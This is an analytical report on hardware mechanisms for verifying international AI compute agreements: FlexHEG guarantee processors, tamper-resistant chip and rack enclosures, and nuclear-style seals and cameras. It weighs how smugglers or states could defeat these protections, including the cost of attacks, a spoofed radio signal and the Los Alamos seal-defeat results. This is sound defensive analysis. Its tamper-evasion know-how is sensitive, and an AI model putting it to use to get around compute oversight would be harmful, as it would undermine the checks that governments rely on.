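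The idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In his original version, each device would enforce rules that several countries had agreed on. It would never report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set the goal that the chips withstand tampering "even from state-level adversaries". ARIA commissioned a fuller study the next year. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

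### The guarantee processor

The small computer inside the shell is called the guarantee processor. It observes what the accelerator does and signs statements about it with a secret key. For example, it could help a country show that it had kept to a limit on the size of training runs:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the arithmetic operations that its own accelerator performs.
2. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the processor attaches a list of all the chips whose work went into that data, with a count for each.
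3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list, and keeps the higher count for chips that are already there.
4. When training ends, a processor adds up the list and signs a statement that the model took fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't have to reveal the exact number.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. The list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

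The accuracy of these counts depends on how much of the accelerator's activity the processor can observe. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", which places the processor on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box, so the counts don't depend on the honesty of the accelerator's maker or the accuracy of the accelerator's own reports. The processor can also encrypt data leaving the accelerator so that only approved devices can read it. For an H100, they estimate that encryption would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3% for its faster links to neighbouring chips, and 11% for traffic to and from its own memory.

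The most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock is the network interface controller, the component that connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already replaces this component with its own version. But an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and only 128 with the wider network, so an interlock there would miss most of the traffic. The processor could also read the accelerator's memory and recompute random samples of its work, but the readings would pass through other components, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify them.

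### From intrusion to response

The enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. It works much like the mesh and key erasure in certified bank modules, but it has to protect a chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. One option is to circulate coolant in a closed loop inside the shell and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe runs from the outside to the chip.

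If a laboratory cut into the shell to get at the signing key, the device would respond roughly as follows.

1. The laboratory disconnects the power, but a battery keeps the sensors running.
2. The cut changes the electrical properties of the mesh in the wall. Other sensors may notice a change in temperature or in how radio waves travel inside the shell.
3. A detection circuit reacts within about a millisecond. It is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.
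4. The circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key.
5. If the designers have chosen the stronger response, it also disables the accelerator permanently, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.
6. The device stops sending its regular "all OK" signal, which tells anyone monitoring it to investigate.

Without step 5, the laboratory cannot forge statements but still has a working accelerator. This may be acceptable if the inspecting party only wants evidence of past work, but not if it needs to stop a state that has openly left the agreement.

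A gentler alternative to destroying the chip would be to encrypt its firmware with a key that only an intact enclosure can produce. But an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Physical destruction does not have this weakness. A bank of capacitors that sends a damaging voltage through the chip could be added to existing designs, while fuses throughout the circuit would require a new chip.

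Destroying the chip when an attack fails also makes unreliable attacks expensive. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and every failure ruins a chip, the attacker loses an average of 1/*p* − 1 chips per success. The table uses the earlier price of $35,000 per chip and leaves out labour and equipment.

| Success rate | Chips ruined per success | Loss per working chip | Loss for 5,000 working chips |
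|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | $3,900 | $19 million |
| 50% | 1 | $35,000 | $175 million |
| 10% | 9 | $315,000 | $1.6 billion |

A smuggler who can spend $7,000 per chip on a bypass would need an attack that works more than 83% of the time. A state with the $1 billion budget of RAND's top category could obtain 5,000 chips even if only 15% of its attacks worked. An enclosure that usually destroys the chip could therefore put the smuggler out of business without stopping a determined government.

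### Why the designs would be open

A state is unlikely to accept a sealed computer on its own chips unless it can examine the design, and even then it may suspect a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to be fully open source. Experts from each side could pick chips at random, take them apart under a microscope and compare them with the published design. Publishing and checking the design is more practical for a guarantee processor than for an accelerator, because the processor is smaller and simpler, and its design reveals no trade secrets about the accelerator. Each device could also contain processors from several manufacturers and follow the majority if the processors disagreed.

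Software updates would need signatures from an agreed number of states, so that no country could change the rules alone. The processor could block the accelerator if its owner went, for example, three months without installing an update. This would get security fixes to every chip, but it would also give the states that sign updates power over other countries' computing.

Publishing a design is riskier for physical protection than for cryptography, because physical protection often relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works, while a good cipher's security depends on a secret key. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the top FIPS 140 rating, and their makers, IBM and Private Machines, published little about how the devices resist tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest publishing some details for outside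 testing and keeping others confidential. But a state would have to take the confidential part on trust, which open designs were supposed to avoid.

### What the designers claim now

Petrie and colleagues say the enclosures would need to "resist even highly-motivated nation states". They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has publicly broken the top-rated IBM and Private Machines devices, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. They find it hard to estimate how much this would cost per device.

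How well the enclosure would protect chips against a state depends largely on this unknown cost. RAND's top category of operation could spend up to $200,000 on each of 5,000 chips, so an enclosure that cost $20,000 to defeat would hardly limit it. If each enclosure cost $2 million to defeat, the same budget would cover only 500 chips.

Petrie and colleagues describe early systems that are much simpler than the original idea. These might rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras. One modified network controller might serve a whole server or a small group of servers. If a sensor detected an intruder, the system could wipe its memory and the code it needs to start up.

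By 2025, the proposal had moved from replacing inspectors to giving them better evidence, and early versions would probably also need occasional physical inspections. The original idea required people to trust that the rule-checking, the updates and the physical protection were all essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues consider such trust implausible for a technology that has not been widely used. Inspectors need a register of each device's owner and location, so the new version also gives up much of the privacy that Dalrymple wanted.

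### Time, money and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million. They estimate 2–10 person-years of work for the enclosure, 12–44 for the guarantee processor, about 24 for recording what the accelerators compute, and at least 14 for checking those records against rules. The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, or two to three years for a team of 30.

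The enclosure in this programme is only tamper-evident, and they think one could be ready to deploy in one to three years. They see an enclosure that could stop a state from openly breaking an agreement as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible. The published budget covers only the tamper-evident enclosure, which would still need inspectors.

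How soon FlexHEG could be in use depends on how it is added to accelerators:

- If engineers can add it to existing hardware without much difficulty, deployment could take two to four years.
- If it has to be part of the accelerator, chipmakers might need one to four years to change their designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

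If work began in January 2027, the add-on version could arrive between 2029 and 2031, and the built-in version would replace it between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Only an add-on started when they published in 2025 and developed on the fastest schedule would have met that target.

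They guess that buyers might ordinarily accept a cost increase of only 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. On a $35,000 chip, 1–2% would be $350 to $700, which would have to cover a processor, sensors, a battery and a sealed cooling system.

Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and say funders announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms more broadly. Even if all of the 2025 money went to FlexHEG, the total of $6 million to $14 million would be near the bottom of the range that Petrie and Aarne consider necessary.

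The interim report described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 per unit. Petrie and colleagues did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The 2025 engineering study mentions a prototype that monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail. Such prototypes can show whether the monitoring works, but not whether an enclosure would keep out a state laboratory.

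### Problems a separate device avoids, and problems it keeps

Baker and colleagues list the obstacles to trusting security features built into AI chips. They class FlexHEG as an "off-chip" approach because a separate device does the checking, and they argue that off-chip approaches avoid the worst of these obstacles.

| Problem | Features built into the accelerator | A separate FlexHEG device |
|---|---|---|
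| Track record | Researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections | Dedicated security devices have a poor record too |
| Complexity and incentives | Security competes with speed and release dates | A simpler device whose designers can put security first |
| Untrusted makers | The inspecting party may not trust the designer or the factory | Both sides can examine the design and watch production |
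| Untrusted surroundings | The inspected state controls the building | The same |
| Flaws found after deployment | Updates can fix some firmware, but not circuits | The same, and updates cannot strengthen the shell |
| Replacement | Possibly millions of accelerators | Cheaper, if the device comes off without harming the chip |

These advantages depend on keeping the device separate from the accelerator. In the slower deployment plan, chipmakers put the guarantee processor inside the accelerator, which makes the processor harder to tamper with but brings back the problems of complexity, commercial pressure and untrusted makers.

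The condition on replacement also matters because replacing the chips themselves would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspected state could replace a faulty network controller for far less. But it cannot simply swap out an enclosure that destroys its accelerator when opened, so the strongest form of FlexHEG could leave states facing the same $120 billion cost.

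Sealed enclosures would also complicate ordinary repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and the company attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. Technicians could not open a sealed enclosure to fix such a fault, so they would have to replace the whole unit.

Defenders are also at a disadvantage in the market for flaws. Baker and colleagues found that chip and software companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for a report of even a critical hardware flaw. By the earlier estimate, the Super Micro network could have spent $118 million on a bypass. A researcher who found a reusable attack might earn far more by selling it than by reporting it, and a government could outbid both the company and the smugglers.

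Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make several kinds of technical verification work, but expect determined states to find ways around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. They list tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the open problems.

### Years of service without an inspector

A shell that works without inspectors has to withstand attacks invented after it leaves the factory. Its designers must commit to a mesh, a set of sensors and a response to tampering years before the chip goes out of use, while attackers can use new microscopes and lasers as they appear. Petrie and Aarne expect that AI development after 2030 may still run on hardware installed before then. An agreement that limited the production of new chips could keep old ones in service even longer.

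If a state had a 10% chance (an invented figure) each year of finding a reliable way into the enclosure, it would have a 57% chance of finding one within eight years. The other side might not learn that it had.

A state could also afford to destroy many chips for practice. Ruining 1,000 would cost about $35 million, less than 4% of a top-category budget. The "all OK" signal could expose this, since an owner might plausibly report a few chips lost but not hundreds. But someone would have to receive the signals and know how many chips the state should have, and nobody would under Dalrymple's original plan. Even if chips were registered, the register would miss smuggled ones.

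The proponents reply that a FlexHEG does not have to be unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne argue that it only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through surprise inspections. The comparison is poor because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

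A better reply is that the enclosure would not be the only safeguard. Petrie and Aarne expect that a covert attack on chips under a treaty could involve hundreds of specialists, any of whom might talk or attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. Random inspections would add to the risk of being caught. This reply is persuasive when a state cheats in secret, though it means the enclosure is not enough by itself. It is weaker when a state openly leaves the agreement, because Petrie and Aarne think such a state might put thousands of experts to work on finding flaws.

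Petrie and colleagues also use a simple model to argue that imperfect protection could keep an agreement stable. The agreement holds if three conditions are met:

- Other states detect a violation quickly enough to limit the cheater's chance of winning the AI race to 75%.
- States believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- They value winning at no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement.

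With these numbers, cheating is worth about as much as keeping the agreement. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. This result depends heavily on quick detection. If the enclosure failed silently and this raised the cheater's chance of winning from 75% to 95%, cheating would be worth about 1.28, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

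Finally, Petrie and colleagues hope that companies will adopt early versions to protect their models and comply with export rules, so that flaws are found before any treaty depends on the devices. Commercial use would reveal unreliable sensors, false alarms and many software flaws, but it would reveal less about any attacks that states were holding back until a treaty was in force.

Regular inspections would make the requirements for the enclosure much easier to meet. With yearly inspections, it would not have to withstand a laboratory's attacks for eight years, as long as any break-in left a mark that inspectors could find at their next visit.

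## Enclosures around servers and racks

If an enclosure only has to show inspectors that someone broke in, it could be a steel cabinet around a whole server or rack. The accelerators inside would need little tamper resistance of their own, because nobody could reach them without first breaking through the cabinet. Such a cabinet could also enclose chips already in use.

Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy than small ones, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. Their extreme case is an enclosure the size of a data centre. Petrie and colleagues also allow several chips to share one FlexHEG enclosure and guarantee processor.

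An enclosure only prevents physical access. A government could still run a forbidden training job on a sealed rack by sending commands through the network cable, so the enclosure also needs a rule about what may pass through it. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. The enclosure would then have to stop anyone from adding a second cable. Inspectors could also record the traffic that crosses the boundary, an approach that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops.

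### Switches, meshes and covers

The simplest sensor is a switch that trips when someone removes a lid. Amazon uses one in the metal case of a key-storage appliance with a level 3 FIPS certificate, and tripping the switch erases the keys.

A conductive mesh inside the panels can also detect a hole wide enough to break one of its tracks. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examined an IBM module in which the tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. A rival module from HP had tracks 1 mm wide and also reached level 4, so you can tell little from the certificate about how fine the mesh is.

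HP's module used ten batteries to keep its sensors running while the machine was unplugged. Such sensors also stay on during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration are more likely to cause false alarms. Manufacturers therefore typically send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, which would be awkward to do with a rack.

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery. It contains a mesh of electrodes. Tiny manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitances (the amounts of charge that pairs of electrodes hold at a given voltage). At the factory, the device measures this pattern, derives a secret key from it, encrypts its sensitive data and discards the key. At every start-up, it measures the pattern again to rebuild the key. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the rebuilt key should be wrong and the data should stay unreadable.

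The team made 115 of these covers, each 14 cm square, and designed them to protect against holes at least 0.3 mm wide. Under ideal conditions, a cover had enough random variation to supply about 665 bits, more than the 256 a strong key needs. Measuring the whole cover took about 0.4 seconds. The team aimed for protection comparable to FIPS level 3 and did not claim to stop every attack. O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring this approach for AI hardware because it could remove the need for batteries.

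A rack cabinet 0.6 m wide, 1.2 m deep and 2.2 m tall (assumed dimensions) has about 9.4 square metres of surface, 480 times as much as one of these covers. But the mesh on a rack might not need to be as fine. A needle that gets through a cabinet wall may still be half a metre from the nearest chip, so the intrusions that matter most are hands, tools and cables.

### Radio inside a closed box

Radio sensing can monitor a metal case without lining its walls. One antenna inside the case transmits and another receives, and everything between them affects the signal. The system records a reference reading while the case is known to be intact, then raises an alarm if a later reading differs by more than a set threshold.

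*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a running Dell server, 76 cm deep and 9 cm tall. For ten days, a robot repeatedly lowered a metal needle 1 mm thick through ready-made holes in the lid to a depth of 4 cm, while the processors alternated between idle and full load. The researchers set the detection threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory analyser, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each.

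These results cover only the part of the server that the antennas reached well. The needle would have fitted into about 50 other holes, most in a shaded area that would need more antennas. Detection was also weaker close to the walls. The tests used only all-metal needles, and the measuring equipment sat outside the case, where a real attacker could have reached it. However, opening a lid changed the signal more than a needle did, and drilling into a live server might set off an alarm that ready-made holes did not.

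Moving parts are a bigger problem. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) inserted a thinner needle, 0.3 mm across, 2 cm into a desktop computer at 250 positions. They used a much narrower band of radio frequencies, which would be easier to license but detects less, and added a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can adjust to change how radio waves travel inside the case.

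| Condition | Readings that gave a false alarm | Needle insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned to ignore the fan | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors largely solved the fan problem, although the system still missed about one needle in five. The 2.4% false alarm rate applies to each reading, so at one reading per second the system would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day.

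### Cameras

Cameras detect people and equipment moving around a rack. Petrie and Aarne note that data centres usually have them already, and that inspectors use round-the-clock video to monitor nuclear materials. A camera can record a rack leaving the room or a technician opening a panel, but cannot see through walls or behind a row of cabinets. The table compares cameras with the other methods.

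| Method | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lid or door switch | Someone opening the lid | A hole elsewhere |
| Mesh-lined panel | A hole or cut that breaks a track | Entry through openings for pipes and cables |
| Cover that forms a key | Damage to the cover, even while unpowered | Movement of the intact box |
| Radio | An open lid, inserted metal, moved parts | Shaded areas and the space near the walls |
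| Camera | People and racks moving | Anything out of view |

### Protected servers on sale and in development

At least one company already sells a server protected against tampering. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about one of its business partners, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first server "with full hardware anti-tamper" to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-2. This is evidence that a server-sized enclosure can pass the hardest FIPS tests, but a rack of accelerators gives off much more heat and needs many more connections.

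TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. The advertisement says the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and lists international governance of AI as one of its uses. TamperSec was still recruiting engineers to design and prototype hardware, so the claim is better read as a goal than a test result.

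### Power, coolant and fibre

A sealed rack still needs electricity, cooling and data. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reports. If each accelerator gave off 1,200 watts, the figure Petrie and Aarne give for the earlier B200, the accelerators alone would produce 86 kilowatts of heat.

Air cooling needs large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path into the box. Radio sensors could check that nobody has disturbed the foam. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, and a similar barrier could protect them where the pipes enter. Alternatively, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the wall, as in the designs for single chips.

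Each opening for power, coolant or fibre interrupts the mesh, so designers would have to build the connectors into the panels and place sensors around them. Inspectors would also need to know how many fibres should pass through the wall, because one extra fibre could bypass a limit on the rack's outside connection. The inspected state would control the power and coolant up to the wall, so sensors inside would need to detect unusual voltages and temperatures.

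Ordinary operation disturbs the sensors too. In the test by Staat and colleagues, the radio signal rose and fell with the server's workload as the processors warmed and cooled. To compensate, they observed the server beforehand and ignored the 30% of frequencies that varied most. They did not test the shocks, damp and larger temperature changes of shipping. Ageing could also shift the signal over several years. Updating the system's reference from time to time could correct for this, but Staat and colleagues warn that it might create new opportunities for attackers.

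### Repairs and who is present

A larger box is more likely to contain something broken. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, it had at most about 360 hardware-related stops in 54 days. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have roughly 11 a year. Restarting a machine fixes some faults. If one stop in four required a technician to open the cabinet (an invented share), technicians in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would open about ten cabinets a day.

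Each time the enclosure is opened, the inspected state gains access to 72 chips without having to defeat the enclosure. If only its own technicians are present, they could alter a chip or add a cable before closing the door. If an inspector has to attend every time, the inspecting party needs permanent staff at the site, and a repair may have to wait for one of them. The inspector also has to understand what the technician is doing.

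Installing spare chips would reduce how often an enclosure has to be opened for repairs. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which keep working after some of their memory fails. Suppose that 5% of accelerators fail permanently each year and a rack needs 64 of its 72. About 99% of racks would still have enough working accelerators at the end of the year, although other parts could fail. The spares would add 12.5% to the number of accelerators needed for the same work. This would probably raise costs by more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think buyers might accept to satisfy regulations.

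Spares also work better in machines like the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches and the rest can continue when one fails. In Google's grid of AI chips, each chip passes data to its neighbours, so a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

Designers could instead put the walls around individual servers. Technicians could swap a faulty server for a sealed spare without opening either one, then repair the faulty one later with inspectors present. Designers could also leave pumps, fans and power supplies outside the protected area, so that technicians could replace them without touching the chips.

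Some sensors make it easier to open an enclosure for repairs. Staat and colleagues point out that a radio system can record a new reference after a repair, while a security mesh cannot be opened and resealed. But any reference, including the first, is only as trustworthy as the contents of the box when the system records it. The enclosure will also protect any altered chip or hidden transmitter that was already in the rack when inspectors closed it.

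### How many alarms and how many exposed chips

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators and each enclosure, whatever its size, has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. Both figures are invented.

| One enclosure around | Enclosures | False alarms per year | Chips exposed by one successful attack | Enclosures to defeat for 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
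| A server of 8 | 12,500 | 125 | 8 | 625 |
| A rack of 72 | 1,389 | 14 | 72 | 70 |

An inspector could thoroughly investigate each of 14 alarms a year, but 1,000 a year would mean nearly three a day, and both sides might come to treat them as routine.

Enclosing whole racks does not reduce the number of chips that false alarms affect. Fourteen false alarms a year at 72 chips each affect about 1,000 chips, as many as 1,000 alarms at one chip each. If every alarm destroyed the chips inside, either design would lose about $35 million worth of chips a year at $35,000 per chip. But a single false alarm in a rack would destroy $2.5 million worth, and few owners would accept that risk. Large enclosures are therefore better suited to recording a break-in or erasing a key than to destroying the chips.

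The 1% rate will probably also change as the box grows, and the result depends on what causes the alarms. To compare by wall area, suppose each single-chip enclosure has a top and a bottom panel, each the size of Immler and colleagues' cover.

| What causes false alarms | Alarms per rack per year | Alarms in the whole data centre |
|---|---|---|
| One shared part, such as the alarm controller | 0.01 | 14 |
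| Parts whose number grows with the number of chips, such as fans | 0.72 | 1,000 |
| Faults anywhere in the mesh, in proportion to its area | 2.4 | about 3,300 |

In the last case, the rack design would have more false alarms than the single-chip design, because a cabinet also encloses cables, switches and empty space, and its walls have a larger total area than 72 small enclosures. A coarser mesh might be more reliable. Designers could also require two different sensors to agree before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but let an attacker escape detection by defeating either sensor.

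Published tests cannot settle which rate is realistic. If a test produces no false alarms, a common statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at three divided by the length of the test. Testing one server for ten days therefore gives a limit of about 110 false alarms a year. Even that limit is optimistic, because Staat and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing the readings. Showing that the rate is below 1% a year would take about 300 enclosure-years without a false alarm, such as 300 racks tested for a year.

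### Against a smuggler

One way for a smuggler to deal with a protected rack is to cut it open. Existing accelerators work without the enclosure, so the smuggler could throw away the cabinet and keep 72 working chips worth about $2.5 million. The enclosure would stop reporting, but that would only give investigators a lead.

A smuggler could also move the rack without opening it. A mesh would stay intact, and a cover that forms a key would still form the same key after the move. The enclosure helps against this only if it detects removal or travel, for example with a switch on the floor bolts or a motion sensor. These would need a battery, because the smuggler would unplug the rack first.

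A motion sensor also must not trigger during legitimate shipping from the factory to the approved buyer, so someone would have to arm it on arrival. A person like the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case could arm it in the wrong building or leave it off.

The enclosure would be more useful combined with a location check. One module inside the cabinet could answer pings for all 72 accelerators, including older ones that cannot reliably answer on their own. A smuggler could otherwise leave the module in Thailand and ship the chips, but removing them from the enclosure would break its wall and stop the module from answering. Commerce might accept such a cabinet under the Chip Security Act, since the June text allows physical mechanisms.

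An enclosure would stop the smuggling itself only if the chips needed something from it to run. At the earlier figure of $7,000 per chip, a smuggling network could spend up to $504,000 per rack on getting around that requirement. The chips would also need new firmware or a new design, which would give up much of the advantage of covering existing hardware.

### Against the state that owns the building

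A government can spend months trying to get through a cabinet wall, and it can choose the side that the cameras cover least and practise on copies. Practice also costs less than with single-chip enclosures, because an empty cabinet with cheap circuit boards may be enough to learn how the wall and sensors react, without ruining $35,000 accelerators.

Without other protections, the wall of a rack enclosure would have to be very strong to resist a state. A state with the $1 billion budget of RAND's top category that wanted 5,000 chips could spend about $14 million on breaking into each of the 70 racks, compared with $200,000 per chip if each chip had its own enclosure. No published test has measured the cost of defeating a protected rack.

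Shaygan Tabar and colleagues considered an attacker who has studied an exact copy of the computer and transmits a signal to hide the needle's effect on the radio waves. They kept the reflector settings secret so the attacker could not predict that effect exactly. With a fairly wide radio band, this kept the share of missed needles below 10%. The test was partly a simulation and used one desktop computer, but it suggests that a copy of the cabinet may not be enough to fool the sensors inside.

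The state also controls the conditions around the enclosure. If a failed cooling pump can cause a false alarm, the state can make pumps fail. After a few months of apparently innocent alarms, the inspecting party might stop taking them seriously or agree to make the sensors less sensitive. Requiring inspectors to examine every rack that raises an alarm would make this tactic less useful, but only if they could keep up with the alarms.

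Larger enclosures also let a covert cheater take fewer risky steps. Suppose that each attack on an enclosure has an independent 2% chance of exposing the operation. A state that had to defeat 70 rack enclosures would have a 24% chance of escaping detection. If it had to defeat 625 server enclosures instead, its chance would be about three in a million. Enclosing each server is therefore a much better deterrent than enclosing each rack, if the enclosures are equally hard to open without a trace. Technicians could still replace a sealed server as a unit, but in the invented example the inspecting party would have to handle 125 false alarms a year instead of 14.

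## Seals and cameras checked by inspectors

Most rack enclosures would record a break-in rather than prevent it, so their value depends on who inspects them and how closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has relied on such evidence of tampering for decades. Its inspectors face much the same difficulty as inspectors of AI chips would. The inspected state owns the material and the building, employs the guards, and is alone with the equipment for most of the year.

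### How the agency uses seals and cameras

Seals serve a different purpose from locks. Johnston (2006) explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that many seals break easily, and that the important thing is that they are hard to repair.

1. An inspector counts or measures what is in a container, closes it, and passes a loop of wire or optical fibre through the lid and the seal. Nobody can then open the lid without disturbing the loop.
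2. The inspector records the seal's serial number and position. For some fibre seals, the record includes a photograph of the end of the fibre bundle, which has its own pattern.
3. On a later visit, an inspector compares the seal with the record. Some types can be read on the spot, with a new photograph of the fibre or an electronic log of whether light stopped travelling round the loop.
4. Inspectors remove other types, fit new ones, and take the old ones away for examination.

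The agency also puts seals on equipment such as reactor components and uses video cameras in stores of spent fuel, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

In 2023, IAEA inspectors verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras, and spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications. For 2024, the IAEA reports more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. About 275 inspectors made up the core group who regularly travelled in 2022, according to an IAEA bulletin, so each makes around 11 visits a year.

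Cameras and seals make up for each other's weaknesses. An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the container, but a broken one may not show who opened it or when. A camera can show both, as long as it has power and a clear view. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved a "dual containment and surveillance system" for a dry storage site in Brazil, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). When two separate systems cover the same material, the failure of one does not leave a gap in the record. Some equipment also sends data to the agency between visits, and in 2022 the IAEA monitored 159 facilities remotely.

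If a seal is intact, the inspector can rely on the earlier count without opening the container. The agency calls this record "continuity of knowledge". A broken seal interrupts the record but doesn't prove that anyone has taken anything, because a forklift may have caught the wire. Inspectors can look at the camera recordings, ask the operator for an explanation and measure the contents again. They fit a new seal if everything is there, but if material is missing and nobody can account for it, governments take up the dispute.

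This last step would be harder with accelerators. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a drum of uranium can weigh the drum to check whether any is missing. But a state might alter a sealed accelerator without removing it, and counting the chips again would not reveal the change.

### The Los Alamos tests

For years, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to get past security seals without detection. By March 1997 it had beaten every design it had studied, according to the laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997). Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* describes 132 successful attacks on 94 designs. The attacks took one practised person 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to about two hours. The average attack cost $56, and none cost more than $750.

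By 2006 the team had examined 244 seal designs in depth, 46 of them in use for nuclear safeguards, and the results were worse than before. Johnston reports that attacks took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. Tools and supplies cost an average of $78 for the first attack on a design and 62 cents for each later one. Devising an attack took 2.3 hours on average, although becoming proficient at it often took much longer.

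These attacks are reusable, and both parts of the cost formula are low for them. At the 2006 averages, opening and closing 5,000 seals would cost about $3,200 in materials and take one person 117 hours. A seal therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of an attack, even for a small smuggling network. Nearly all its protection comes from the chance that an inspector notices the tampering.

An extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader and overlooked visible damage.

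But the tests measured the inspections as well as the seals. Johnston and Garcia counted a seal as defeated if the attacker left no evidence "that can be detected by the inspection protocol used for that seal", so a closer examination might have found traces. Johnston estimates that about 60% of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 30% have more complicated ones. Most of these countermeasures change how people install and check seals. One example is giving inspectors an untouched seal to compare with the one they are checking, which few of them receive.

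Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, concludes that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on the procedures around it, from buying and storing the seals to training inspectors and responding to signs of tampering. A modest seal used carefully can detect more tampering than a sophisticated one used badly. Few organisations seem to act on this. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, found that users almost never made the simple changes that would have improved their seals.

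At a conference on seals, the team asked 72 tamper-detection specialists to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with. They did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is much cruder than a nuclear seal, so this is weak evidence about the IAEA, but it is a reason not to assume that a trained person will notice tampering.

### Seals as one layer among several

The Los Alamos team pointed out in its 1997 announcement that seals are only one part of a security programme, and that defeating one does not automatically defeat the whole. Someone who can reclose a seal perfectly still has to reach it without appearing on camera, and the material still has to pass the next measurement.

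The record of nuclear inspections supports this reply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three families of nuclear agreements and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each. For agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, that system is the IAEA's inspections with the wider access that most states have now accepted. The record might make inspections look more effective than they are, since Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and it would not include violations that went undetected. Even so, states have found this system hard to cheat, although it includes seals that one person can defeat in minutes.

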